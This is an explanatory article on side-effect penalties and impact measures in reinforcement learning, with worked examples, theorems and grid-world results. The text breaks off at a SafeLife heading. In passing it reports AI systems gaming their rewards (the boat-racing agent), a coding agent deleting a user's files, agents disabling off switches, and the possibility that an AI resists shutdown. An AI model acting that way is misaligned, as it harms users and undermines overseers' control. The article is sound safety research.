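# Hand-set penalties for side effects in reinforcement learning: how they go wrong and how to correct them

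## What a side-effect penalty is and how an agent responds to it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives points for what follows, and over many attempts learns to favour whatever has earned it more points. A side-effect penalty is a deduction from those points. Designers add one because a program can do harm while carrying out its task. For example, a delivery robot can break a vase, a driverless car can hit somebody, and a program that writes software can delete its user's files. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, which includes nuisances as well as disasters. One of the paper's examples is a car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules but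 drives through a puddle without slowing and soaks the people on the pavement.

The learning program goes by the name of agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, breaks the interaction into time steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy. The sum of the rewards over one run, from start to finish, is the return:

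G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so training looks for the policy with the highest average return. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an effective agent considers the reward it can expect to collect from an action onwards, not just the immediate reward. Taking a penalty now can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to a large enough gain later.

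The designer writes the reward function. With one listed harm it looks like this:

written reward = task reward − λ × harm

"Harm" is how much of the harm happened (1 if the vase broke, 0 if it didn't), and λ, the penalty weight, is the number of points the designer subtracts for each unit. If the designer lists a second harm, it has its own weight and is subtracted separately. The written reward differs from the true reward, which would count everything the designer and other affected people care about, weighted correctly. Nobody has that function for a real office or street. The research literature often calls the written reward a "proxy" for the true reward.

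Training uses a single number, the reward minus the penalty, which doesn't show whether any points were lost for doing something wrong. A quick delivery that breaks a vase and a slow delivery that causes no damage therefore count as equally good if both have a return of 12.

### Why designers add penalties

The modern discussion of the problem begins with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which lists side effects first among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their example is a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They argue that a reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" about the rest. In the formula above, leaving a harm out is the same as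 setting its λ to zero. An agent with such a reward may cause major disruption for a very small gain on its task, because its reward subtracts nothing for the disruption.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could subtract points for knocking over the vase. But the robot could also disrupt many other things in the room, for example by shorting out a socket or damaging the walls, and they argue that it may not be feasible to think of every such disruption and assign it a penalty. They also expect the forgotten effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they want them, so a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better.

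*Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, repeats the argument with a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats. Outdoors, they add, it may be unable to avoid running over ants. For side effects like this, the designer needs a penalty large enough that the robot goes around when that is easy, but small enough that it otherwise carries on with its task.

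### A worked example: the parcel robot

A robot earns 20 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for each step it takes. The short route takes 5 steps and breaks a vase. The long route takes 9 steps and breaks nothing. The robot can also stay in its dock and score 0. The designer subtracts λ points if the robot breaks the vase. Suppose the vase is really worth 6 points.

| Choice | Written return | With λ = 3 | With λ = 20 | True return |
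| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route, vase broken | 15 − λ | 12 | −5 | 9 |
| Long route | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty the short route wins by 15 to 11. It would win even if the safe route were only one step longer.

With a penalty of λ for breaking the vase, the robot still breaks it if 15 − λ is more than 11, that is, if λ is below 4. This threshold equals the four points the robot would lose by taking the detour, which adds four steps at a point each. It doesn't depend on the value of the vase.

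Now suppose a locked door blocks the long route. The robot can take the short route and score 15 − λ, or stay in its dock and score 0. If λ is below 15, a well-trained robot delivers the parcel and breaks the vase, but if λ is above 15, it never leaves its dock because doing nothing scores higher.

Under these thresholds, if the vase is worth 6, a robot with λ = 3 breaks it even though a better route is open, and gets a true return of 9 instead of 11. With λ = 20, the robot behaves perfectly until the door is locked. It then stays in the dock for a true return of 0, although breaking the vase to make the delivery would have returned 9. The robot does too much damage with the small penalty and too little work with the large one, even though it maximizes the written return in both cases.

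*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Here that order is long route, short route, dock. A λ of 3 swaps the two routes, and a λ of 20 puts the dock above the short route. Any λ between 4 and 15 keeps the order intact, so a designer who chose 5 or 14 would see the agent behave correctly in this building, whether the door was open or locked, and could not tell from that behaviour that λ was wrong.

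An error in λ would show up in some other building. Let the saving, s, be the number of task points the robot gains by breaking the vase, compared with the best it can do without breaking it. The robot breaks the vase when s is more than λ, but it should do so only when s is more than 6. The two rules disagree when s falls between λ and 6, so only λ = 6 is right in every building. Each mistake loses the difference between s and 6. With λ = 3, the robot wrongly breaks the vase when s is between 3 and 6, and loses at most 3 points each time. With λ = 20, it wrongly spares the vase when s is between 6 and 20, and can lose up to 14 points each time.

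An agent trained with a penalty still causes a harm if doing so saves more than the penalty subtracts. If the harm happens only some of the time, it lowers the average return by less than the full penalty. For example, if the short route broke the vase on only one trip in five, its average written return would be 15 − λ/5, and λ would have to exceed 20 for the long route's return of 11 to be higher. Taking the short route can be the right choice, since at the vase's true value of 6 it would be better by 13.8 to 11.

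OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning, describes the same effect using money. A self-driving car earns a sum for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. OpenAI reports seeing this in its own training runs, and prefers to set a limit on the collision rate and adjust the fine during training until the car meets it.

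Too large a collision penalty affects a car as λ = 20 affected the robot. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the worry that a heavy collision penalty leaves the car standing still. The cause differs slightly from the parcel example. A car that is still learning drives badly, so its penalties from driving exceed its rewards. The algorithm correctly finds that its current policy is not safe enough, and the car stops moving before it has had the practice that would make it safe. Both agents end up in an inaction trap, where they avoid penalties by doing nothing useful.

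The example depended heavily on the assumption that the vase was worth 6 on the same scale as the steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a car for which every road to the destination has puddles. Like the robot behind the locked door, it can't do its job without a side effect, so somebody has to decide how much splashing a trip is worth. They expect the answer to depend on how much the users will tolerate, and to be hard to find when the task and the side effect are measured in different units, such as minutes of travel and number of pedestrians splashed.

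### A harm left out, a wrong size, a wrong measure

A penalty scheme can leave a harm out, give it the wrong size, or measure the wrong thing.

In the puddle example, the reward counts travel time but not the harm to pedestrians' clothes, so the optimal policy is to drive fast through the water. Knox and colleagues describe a reward for progress towards the destination that leaves out the passenger's comfort, under which the car may learn to accelerate hard and jerk about. Adding a penalty for one harm doesn't prevent the harms still missing from the reward, and can even cause them, as when a robot steers round the vase and through the flower bed.

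Penalties of the wrong size are common in published work. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone affected would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate the returns of both drives for nine published reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

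A penalty can measure the wrong thing. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto suggest that one might give a can-collecting robot negative reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. Penalizing bumps measures the harm itself, but penalizing the robot for being yelled at measures a person's reaction, so a robot with only that penalty could score well by bumping into things in empty rooms. The best-known case of a wrong measure involves a task reward rather than a penalty. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human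 players.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, classifies these errors slightly differently. Their "misweighting" is a wrong size, and their "ontological" error is mostly a wrong measure. They also count as ontological a pandemic-policy reward that ignored political damage, which looks more like a harm left out. A "scope" error measures the right thing over too small an area. For instance, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

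Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks and trained agents of increasing capability on them. As capability increased, the true reward fell in one of the four misweighted cases and in four of the other five. Nine hand-built cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is what we would expect from the parcel arithmetic, since a wrong penalty does no damage until some saving falls between it and the right penalty. The line between safe and unsafe cases is not firm, either. One of the misweighted cases counted as harmless was a reward for the Atari game Riverraid that penalized jerky movement too little. When an agent was trained on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

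### When the reward is not at fault

A robot may also break the vase because it hasn't yet learned to steer. Amodei and colleagues distinguish this from having a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In the parcel example, a robot with λ = 6 that still takes the short route gets 9 points when it could get 11, so more training should correct the mistake. With λ = 3, the robot that breaks the vase gets 12 points, the most it can get, so more training will make it break vases more reliably.

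Pan and colleagues observed this in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. The designer cared about commuting time, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp so that the other traffic didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck.

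To tell whether harmful behaviour comes from a bad reward or bad learning, one needs to know the return it earned. Published papers often omit this. Knox and colleagues checked eight driving papers and found that only three reported it. For most of the eight, readers cannot tell how much the reward contributed to the frequent collisions and how much imperfect training did.

Recent incidents with coding agents are hard to classify for a similar reason. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the home directory on his Mac during a cleanup task. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model typically tries to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, then deletes the real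 home directory by "an honest mistake". By that explanation, the deletion was a failure of skill.

OpenAI had used reward to address a related problem. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Checking what a command will delete takes extra steps, and if the training penalty for lost files is too small, taking those steps doesn't increase the model's reward. A mistake like GPT-5.6's could therefore be partly the result of a penalty set too low, and Sottiaux's explanation doesn't rule that out.

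Idleness can mislead in the same way. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars lacked the information that the birds would move if a car edged forward, and adding it solved the problem, although the behavior looked like the result of a collision penalty set far too high.

An agent can also do harm when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes systems that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose that every vase in the training buildings stood on a red rug. A robot could earn a perfect return by learning to keep off red rugs, and would then knock over any vase in its path on a bare floor. Raising λ would change nothing, because the robot never incurred the penalty in training. It needs to train in buildings where the vases stand somewhere else.

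## Listing the harms, and what happens to those left out

Each penalty applies to a particular harm, so the designer starts by listing harms. For the parcel robot, the designer might first walk the route and note whatever the robot could hit or spoil. Simulator tests and reports about products already in use add more entries. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep a public collection of side effects they found in news stories and papers, and invite readers to add to it.

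The list will still be too short, because side effects are hard to foresee, customers use a system in places unlike those where its designers tested it, and people differ in what they mind. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. A team that tested its machine in homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would have had little reason to list this harm.

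In August 2024, the driverless taxi company Waymo came across an unlisted harm. Its cars honked at each other at all hours while waiting between trips in a rented San Francisco lot, and they disturbed neighbours' sleep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* reports Waymo's explanation that it had recently added a feature that honks when another car reverses too close, to prevent low-speed collisions. The feature worked well on the street, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate" how often it would go off in a lot full of its own cars, and the company changed the software. Waymo's statement doesn't mention a training penalty, but a penalty on low-speed collisions, with none on noise, would favour the same behaviour.

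Some harms stay off the list because the robot's sensors don't detect them. A robot whose camera faces forward can't see the mud its wheels throw up behind it. A person could watch and supply the penalty instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the robot may then only need to observe the conditions that lead to the harm, so it could learn to slow down on wet soil without detecting the splash. Even when a robot can detect damage, such as a scratch it left on a wall, it may have no information that people mind it.

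Other harms fall on people the designer did not consult. In early 2026 a Chicago alderman, Daniel La Spata, refused to let delivery robots expand in his ward after a community meeting and a survey of residents. Neighbours and disability advocates had raised concerns about safety and access, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). A robot loses no points for waiting on a dropped kerb unless somebody has told the designer that wheelchair users need the kerb to cross the road.

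Experts leave things out too. In 2024 MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported on a comparison of published lists of AI risks. Of the 23 kinds of risk the researchers identified, the average list mentioned 34 percent and the fullest 70 percent. These kinds are broad, such as loss of privacy, and the designer of one robot has a narrower range of harms to list. Still, the researchers' combined list had grown to 24 kinds by December 2025, according to the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

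### Harms to what people know or believe

A robot can do harm by changing what people know or believe, even if it leaves every object intact. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define an epistemic side effect as a change in the knowledge or beliefs of a person or another machine that the agent's objective doesn't explicitly specify. A robot can create a false belief by giving wrong information, or by moving something while nobody is looking, so that a belief about where it is stops being true. It can also leave people not knowing where their things are. Even a true belief can lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed. His virtual assistant corrects him, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

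Standard reward functions have no term for any of this, because they depend on the state of the environment and not on what anyone believes about it. Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a small simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal, and then a person comes in to fetch something. The robot and the person each lose one point for every action they take. The person can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot.

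A robot rewarded only for cooking put the dishes and utensils away in the corner cupboard because that was quicker. A person who wanted the dishes lost 7 points looking for them. In a variant where the person checked only one cupboard, they never found the dishes. The remedy gives the robot an extra reward at the end of its run, proportional to the return the person can expect from then on. With this reward, the robot lost 4 more points by putting everything back where it came from, and the person lost none.

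The researchers also computed the extra reward as though the person could see everything, so it accounted only for physical side effects. In one test, a robot using this reward knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign. The person slipped and lost 10 points, which the robot could have prevented by taking a detour with a 2-point penalty. In another test, the robot left a cupboard open, and the person ate expired food from it, fell ill and lost 8 points.

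The researchers ran five tests in a toy kitchen and wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. Their method also discourages false beliefs only where they make the person lose points. Still, the sign example is a useful warning for anyone who sets penalties by hand. A designer who listed the sign as an object would probably set a small penalty for knocking it over, based on the effort of standing it up again, but nearly all the harm came from what somebody believed about the floor once the sign was down.

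### Seven properties of a side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | How bad it is, from mild to safety-critical | A car that misses a construction worker's hand signals is a safety-critical case |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it | Repainting removes marks on a wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
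| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without it | Splashing is unavoidable if every road has puddles |
| Frequency | How common it is | Pushing a box dirties rugs, which happens often only where there are many rugs |
| Stochasticity | Whether it follows every time | A robot that slips may scratch the wall on one slip in five |
| Observability | Whether the agent can detect it | Mud behind a robot with a forward camera |
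| Exclusivity | Whether it stops the agent finishing its task | A broken vase doesn't stop the delivery |

Whether a harm prevents the robot from completing its task (its exclusivity) matters most for gaps in the list. If a harm prevents the delivery, the task reward falls, so the designer can discover the harm without having listed it. A harm that doesn't affect the task gives no such signal, and Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it hard to identify at design time. Reversibility matters more when the robot learns in a real building, where each lesson about an irreversible harm involves permanent damage, such as a broken vase.

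They suspect that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to take the product out of service. The research covers stochastic side effects poorly. Eight of the ten methods in their survey deal only with harms that follow every time, which leaves out the wall that the robot scratches on one slip in five.

### The garden that nobody listed

Suppose the parcel robot's long route crosses a garden and ruins it. The garden is worth 8 points and isn't on the list. The vase is worth 6, as before.

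| Choice | Written return, no penalty | Written return, λ = 6 | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route, vase broken | 15 | 9 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Long route, garden ruined | 11 | 11 | 11 − 8 = 3 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase, for a true return of 9, the best possible in this building. The designer notices the broken vase and adds a penalty of the right size. The robot switches to the long route, and the true return drops to 3. The correct penalty on one harm has made the overall outcome worse, though the designer's log records a return of 11 and no broken vases. A penalty of 3, which is too small for the vase, would not have lowered the true return here, because the robot keeps to the short route for any λ below 4.

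If the garden is worth g points, the long route has a true return of 11 − g, which is less than the short route's 9 whenever g is more than 2. So the vase penalty still helps if the detour spoils only a little grass. But the designer can't tell which case applies without knowing about the garden.

Including the vase in the penalty can still be worthwhile. In a building without a garden on the long route, the penalty raises the true return from 9 to 11, a gain of 2, and in a building with one it lowers the return by 6. The gains outweigh the losses as long as fewer than one building in four has such a garden. But the garden owners bear the whole loss, and if there are few of them, it barely changes the average over all buildings. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that redesigning a reward can introduce new risks, and call for exhaustive evaluation before the system goes back into use.

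### What happens to attributes the reward leaves out

The robot ruined the garden once, for a loss of 8. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how large such losses can get if an agent keeps getting better at an incomplete objective.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numerical attributes, s₁ to s_L. People value each attribute, so higher numbers are better and a side effect appears as a fall in one or more of them. Attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The attributes also share a limited resource, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that rises with every attribute. True utility, U, also rises with every attribute. Written utility, Ũ, depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those. C, U and Ũ are all continuous. The agent may follow any path through feasible states, provided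 its written utility converges to the highest feasible value.

By Theorem 1, if the agent's path converges to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. Lowering it a little would free some of the resource without reducing the written utility. The agent could then use the freed resource to increase a mentioned attribute and score higher, so this can't have been the final state.

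That may not matter much if the unmentioned attributes are unimportant, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any u, any written utility of the kind described and any unmentioned attribute, optimization eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, provided the attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, this guarantee holds only if the sets are compact.

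The proof uses the same swap. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest written utility. From that state, lowering an unmentioned attribute frees resources to raise a mentioned one. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state has a higher written utility than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that pushes written utility towards its maximum must therefore end up in states worth less than u. For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take a set that isn't compact and construct a written utility that an agent can maximize while repeatedly returning to states worth at least u.

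Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the users' limited attention. Let zero be the floor for each. (Below zero the squares would grow again, so a worse result would use up more attention.)

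Revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being all start at 5. Their squares add up to 100, and their total is 20, the highest possible. If the written utility includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to √50 (about 7.07) each, while diversity and well-being fall to zero. Written utility rises from 10 to 14.1, but true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

The decline may not start immediately. A system that starts at 3, 3, 6, 6 can pass through 5, 5, 5, 5 before reaching the same end state. True utility then rises from 18 to 20 before it falls, and a designer who checked only the first half of the run would conclude that the reward was working.

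### Two remedies and Neth's criticism

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to stop the agent from affecting unmentioned attributes. If the recommender starts at 3, 3, 6, 6 and must leave the two sixes unchanged, it can raise revenue and engagement to about 3.74 each. The total rises from 18 to 19.5, and every gain in written utility is real. They concede that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Impact penalties, which need no list of harms, are an attempt to do this.

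Their second remedy is to keep updating the written utility. This achieves nothing against an agent that may wreck an unmentioned attribute for a minute gain before the next update, because then the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. So they assume an agent that wastes nothing and lowers unmentioned attributes only to pay for gains in mentioned ones. The designer should then mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource:

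sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Near the current state, any gain in written utility is then a gain in true utility, so the designer can repeat such steps if the agent doesn't move too far between updates. In the recommender, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At 3, 3, 6, 6 it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the other two, so the designer is right to mention the first two. At 5, 5, 5, 5 all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the designer can reach the best feasible state by combining the remedies. At each update, the designer mentions only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant.

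Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for Theorem 2. In one way it is too weak, because the theorem guarantees a loss only if some floor is low enough. In the recommender example, if the system starts at 3, 3, 3, 3, optimizing revenue and engagement still leads to a total of 14.1, up from 12. Compactness holds whether the total starts at 12 or at 20, so it can't explain why the first run ends in a gain and the second in a loss.

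Compactness is also too strong in one respect, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If no state is worth less than u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is the entire feasible set, which is unbounded below if we ignore the floors, so it isn't compact. Yet we can rescale true utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The agent then ends up in the same bad state as before, although the theorem no longer applies.

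Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the start. If the condition holds, the agent must finish worse off than it began (Theorem 1). It holds at 5, 5, 5, 5, where the total is 20, because the total can't exceed 17.3 without any diversity. A loss is also possible when the condition fails. It fails at 4, 4, 4, 4, where the total is 16, but optimizing two attributes still lowers the total to 14.1.

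A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible states keep some unmentioned attribute above its floor. Under this condition, the agent misses the best outcome but may still improve on the starting point, so Neth measures the loss against both. With the vase penalty in place, the parcel robot in the building with the garden does 6 points worse than it could have and 3 points better than if it had stayed in its dock. If the garden were worth 12, delivering would do more harm than good.

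Neth objects that updating the reward would require the designer to measure every attribute, and how much it matters, in every state. Someone who could do that would have little need for an incomplete reward. Holding attributes constant is no easier if nobody can measure them. Neth finds more promise in the modest plan of watching whether things are getting better or worse overall and stopping when they get worse. This takes much less information, and complaints can supply some of it, as those from Waymo's neighbours did. But harm may appear late or have some other cause, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

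Both works are about objectives that leave something out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective that includes every attribute can also lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off wrongly.

### Which assumptions a real task meets

The model assumes that every attribute uses up some of the shared resource, so an agent can gain by lowering any of them. This is false for most objects in a building. A robot saves no steps by tearing a painting off the wall, so the painting is safe even without a penalty for damaging it. The vase is in danger because it stands in the robot's way. To decide where to look for harms missing from the list, a designer can ask what the robot would save by damaging each object near its possible routes, including routes it doesn't take yet.

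The garden case falls outside the model for the same reason. In the model, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its floor, so adding one at its correct weight can't make the final state worse. In the recommender, for example, adding diversity to the reward raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.3. But the garden was safe until the vase penalty sent the robot across it. The theorems therefore overstate the danger to things that aren't in the agent's way and understate the danger of adding penalties one at a time.

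Written utility in the model also keeps rising as the mentioned attributes rise. The parcel robot earns its 20 points once, and after that it can only save a few steps. A recommender can nearly always gain a little more watch time, so it fits the model much more closely. The possible harm also differs, since a vase can break only once, for a loss of 6 points, while a community's well-being can fall a long way.

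Finally, the theorems describe where an agent ends up if it optimizes without limit, but not how soon it gets there. Actual training stops at some point, so a weak agent may never get near the bad states. A more capable agent is more likely to reach them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

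## Penalising change in general instead of listed harms

If the list of harms is bound to be incomplete, a designer can try subtracting points for any change the agent makes to the world. This is an impact penalty, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give its general form:

written reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

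The penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state, and d measures how far apart the two are. The designer no longer has to list harms, but must choose the baseline, the measure d and a value for λ.

The penalty applies to wanted and unwanted changes alike, so the task reward has to distinguish between them. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot with a vase in its path to a robot that has to make an omelette. Either robot may break something permanently. Going round the vase takes only a few more steps, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the first robot avoid it. The second robot has to break eggs to make the omelette, and it will do so despite the penalty if the reward is large enough. A strict rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette however large the reward.

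### Measuring what the agent can still do

The simplest measure counts the things that differ from the baseline. It penalises pushing a crate across an open floor as much as wedging it in a corner, though the agent can undo only the first. Another measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

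Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y, where γ is 1 or slightly less, and 0 if it can't get there. Then

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all states s and |S| is their number. Only losses count.

Suppose a building contains a vase and a garden, and the robot can permanently ruin either but can undo everything else. With γ = 1, only states that become unreachable count towards the penalty. While both are intact, the robot can reach every state. Once it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the states with an intact vase, which are half of the total, so d = 1/2. If it ruins the garden too, it can reach only a quarter of the states, and d = 3/4. In general, d is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ after n such losses.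 The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore just under twice the penalty for breaking one, which is only slightly better than penalising both equally.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, needs a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

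penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

written reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. For example, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for putting flowers in the vase and another for sweeping the hall. If the robot waits, it could still earn both points, but if its next step breaks the vase, it could earn only the point for sweeping. The penalty before division is 1 and the divisor is 2, so the robot loses λ/2.

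Because of the absolute value, the agent is also penalised for becoming more able. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But the absolute value also penalises improvements people would welcome.

Random goals can work because damage that blocks one goal usually blocks others. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, five random goals were enough to stop the agent wedging a crate in a corner. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) tested how well this generalises by giving each agent one of 1,000 new random goals after ten steps. In the crate world, the agent with the penalty did better than an ordinary agent on 78 percent of the goals. In a world with a person walking about, the figure was only 49 percent,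 and the researchers were unsure why.

### How each baseline goes wrong

The obvious baseline for measuring change is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent would be penalised. The agent therefore took the dish off the belt, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility to measure change. It scored 0 on a scale from 0 (always interfering) to 1 (ideal), while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

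The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In a second test, a belt carried a vase towards a drop, and the agent earned 50 points for lifting it off. Since the vase breaks in the world without the agent, the agent was penalised at every step for saving it. Under most versions of the measure, the agent lifted the vase off, earned the 50 points, and then put it back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this test.

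The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is therefore penalised for each action once, and in both tests it behaved well. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, it escapes the penalty, because the vase is still whole when the states are compared, and by the time it lands, the baseline includes the breakage. To correct this, designers simulate the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare the results.

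Turner and colleagues varied these choices one at a time in five grid worlds. An agent passed if it avoided wedging the crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise baseline, gains and losses, simulated future | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
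| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No simulated future | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version that passed every test still fails in a case from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so shutting the door does not reduce the penalty. If the penalty covers gains in what the agent can do as well as losses, shutting the door even adds to it, because the agent can then do more than if it had done nothing.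 The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the vase would have stayed whole if nobody had opened the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to it for that reason.

They also define when an agent has an incentive to interfere. It does if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the impact term. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only those it could also have done after following the baseline. They prove that this removes the incentive in deterministic environments. In the sushi restaurant, agents using a neural-network approximation of the method interfered 0.64 times per run without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The approximation was less reliable at preventing side effects. In a puzzle where an ordinary agent caused three per run, an agent using the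 approximation still caused about one.

### The SafeLife experiments

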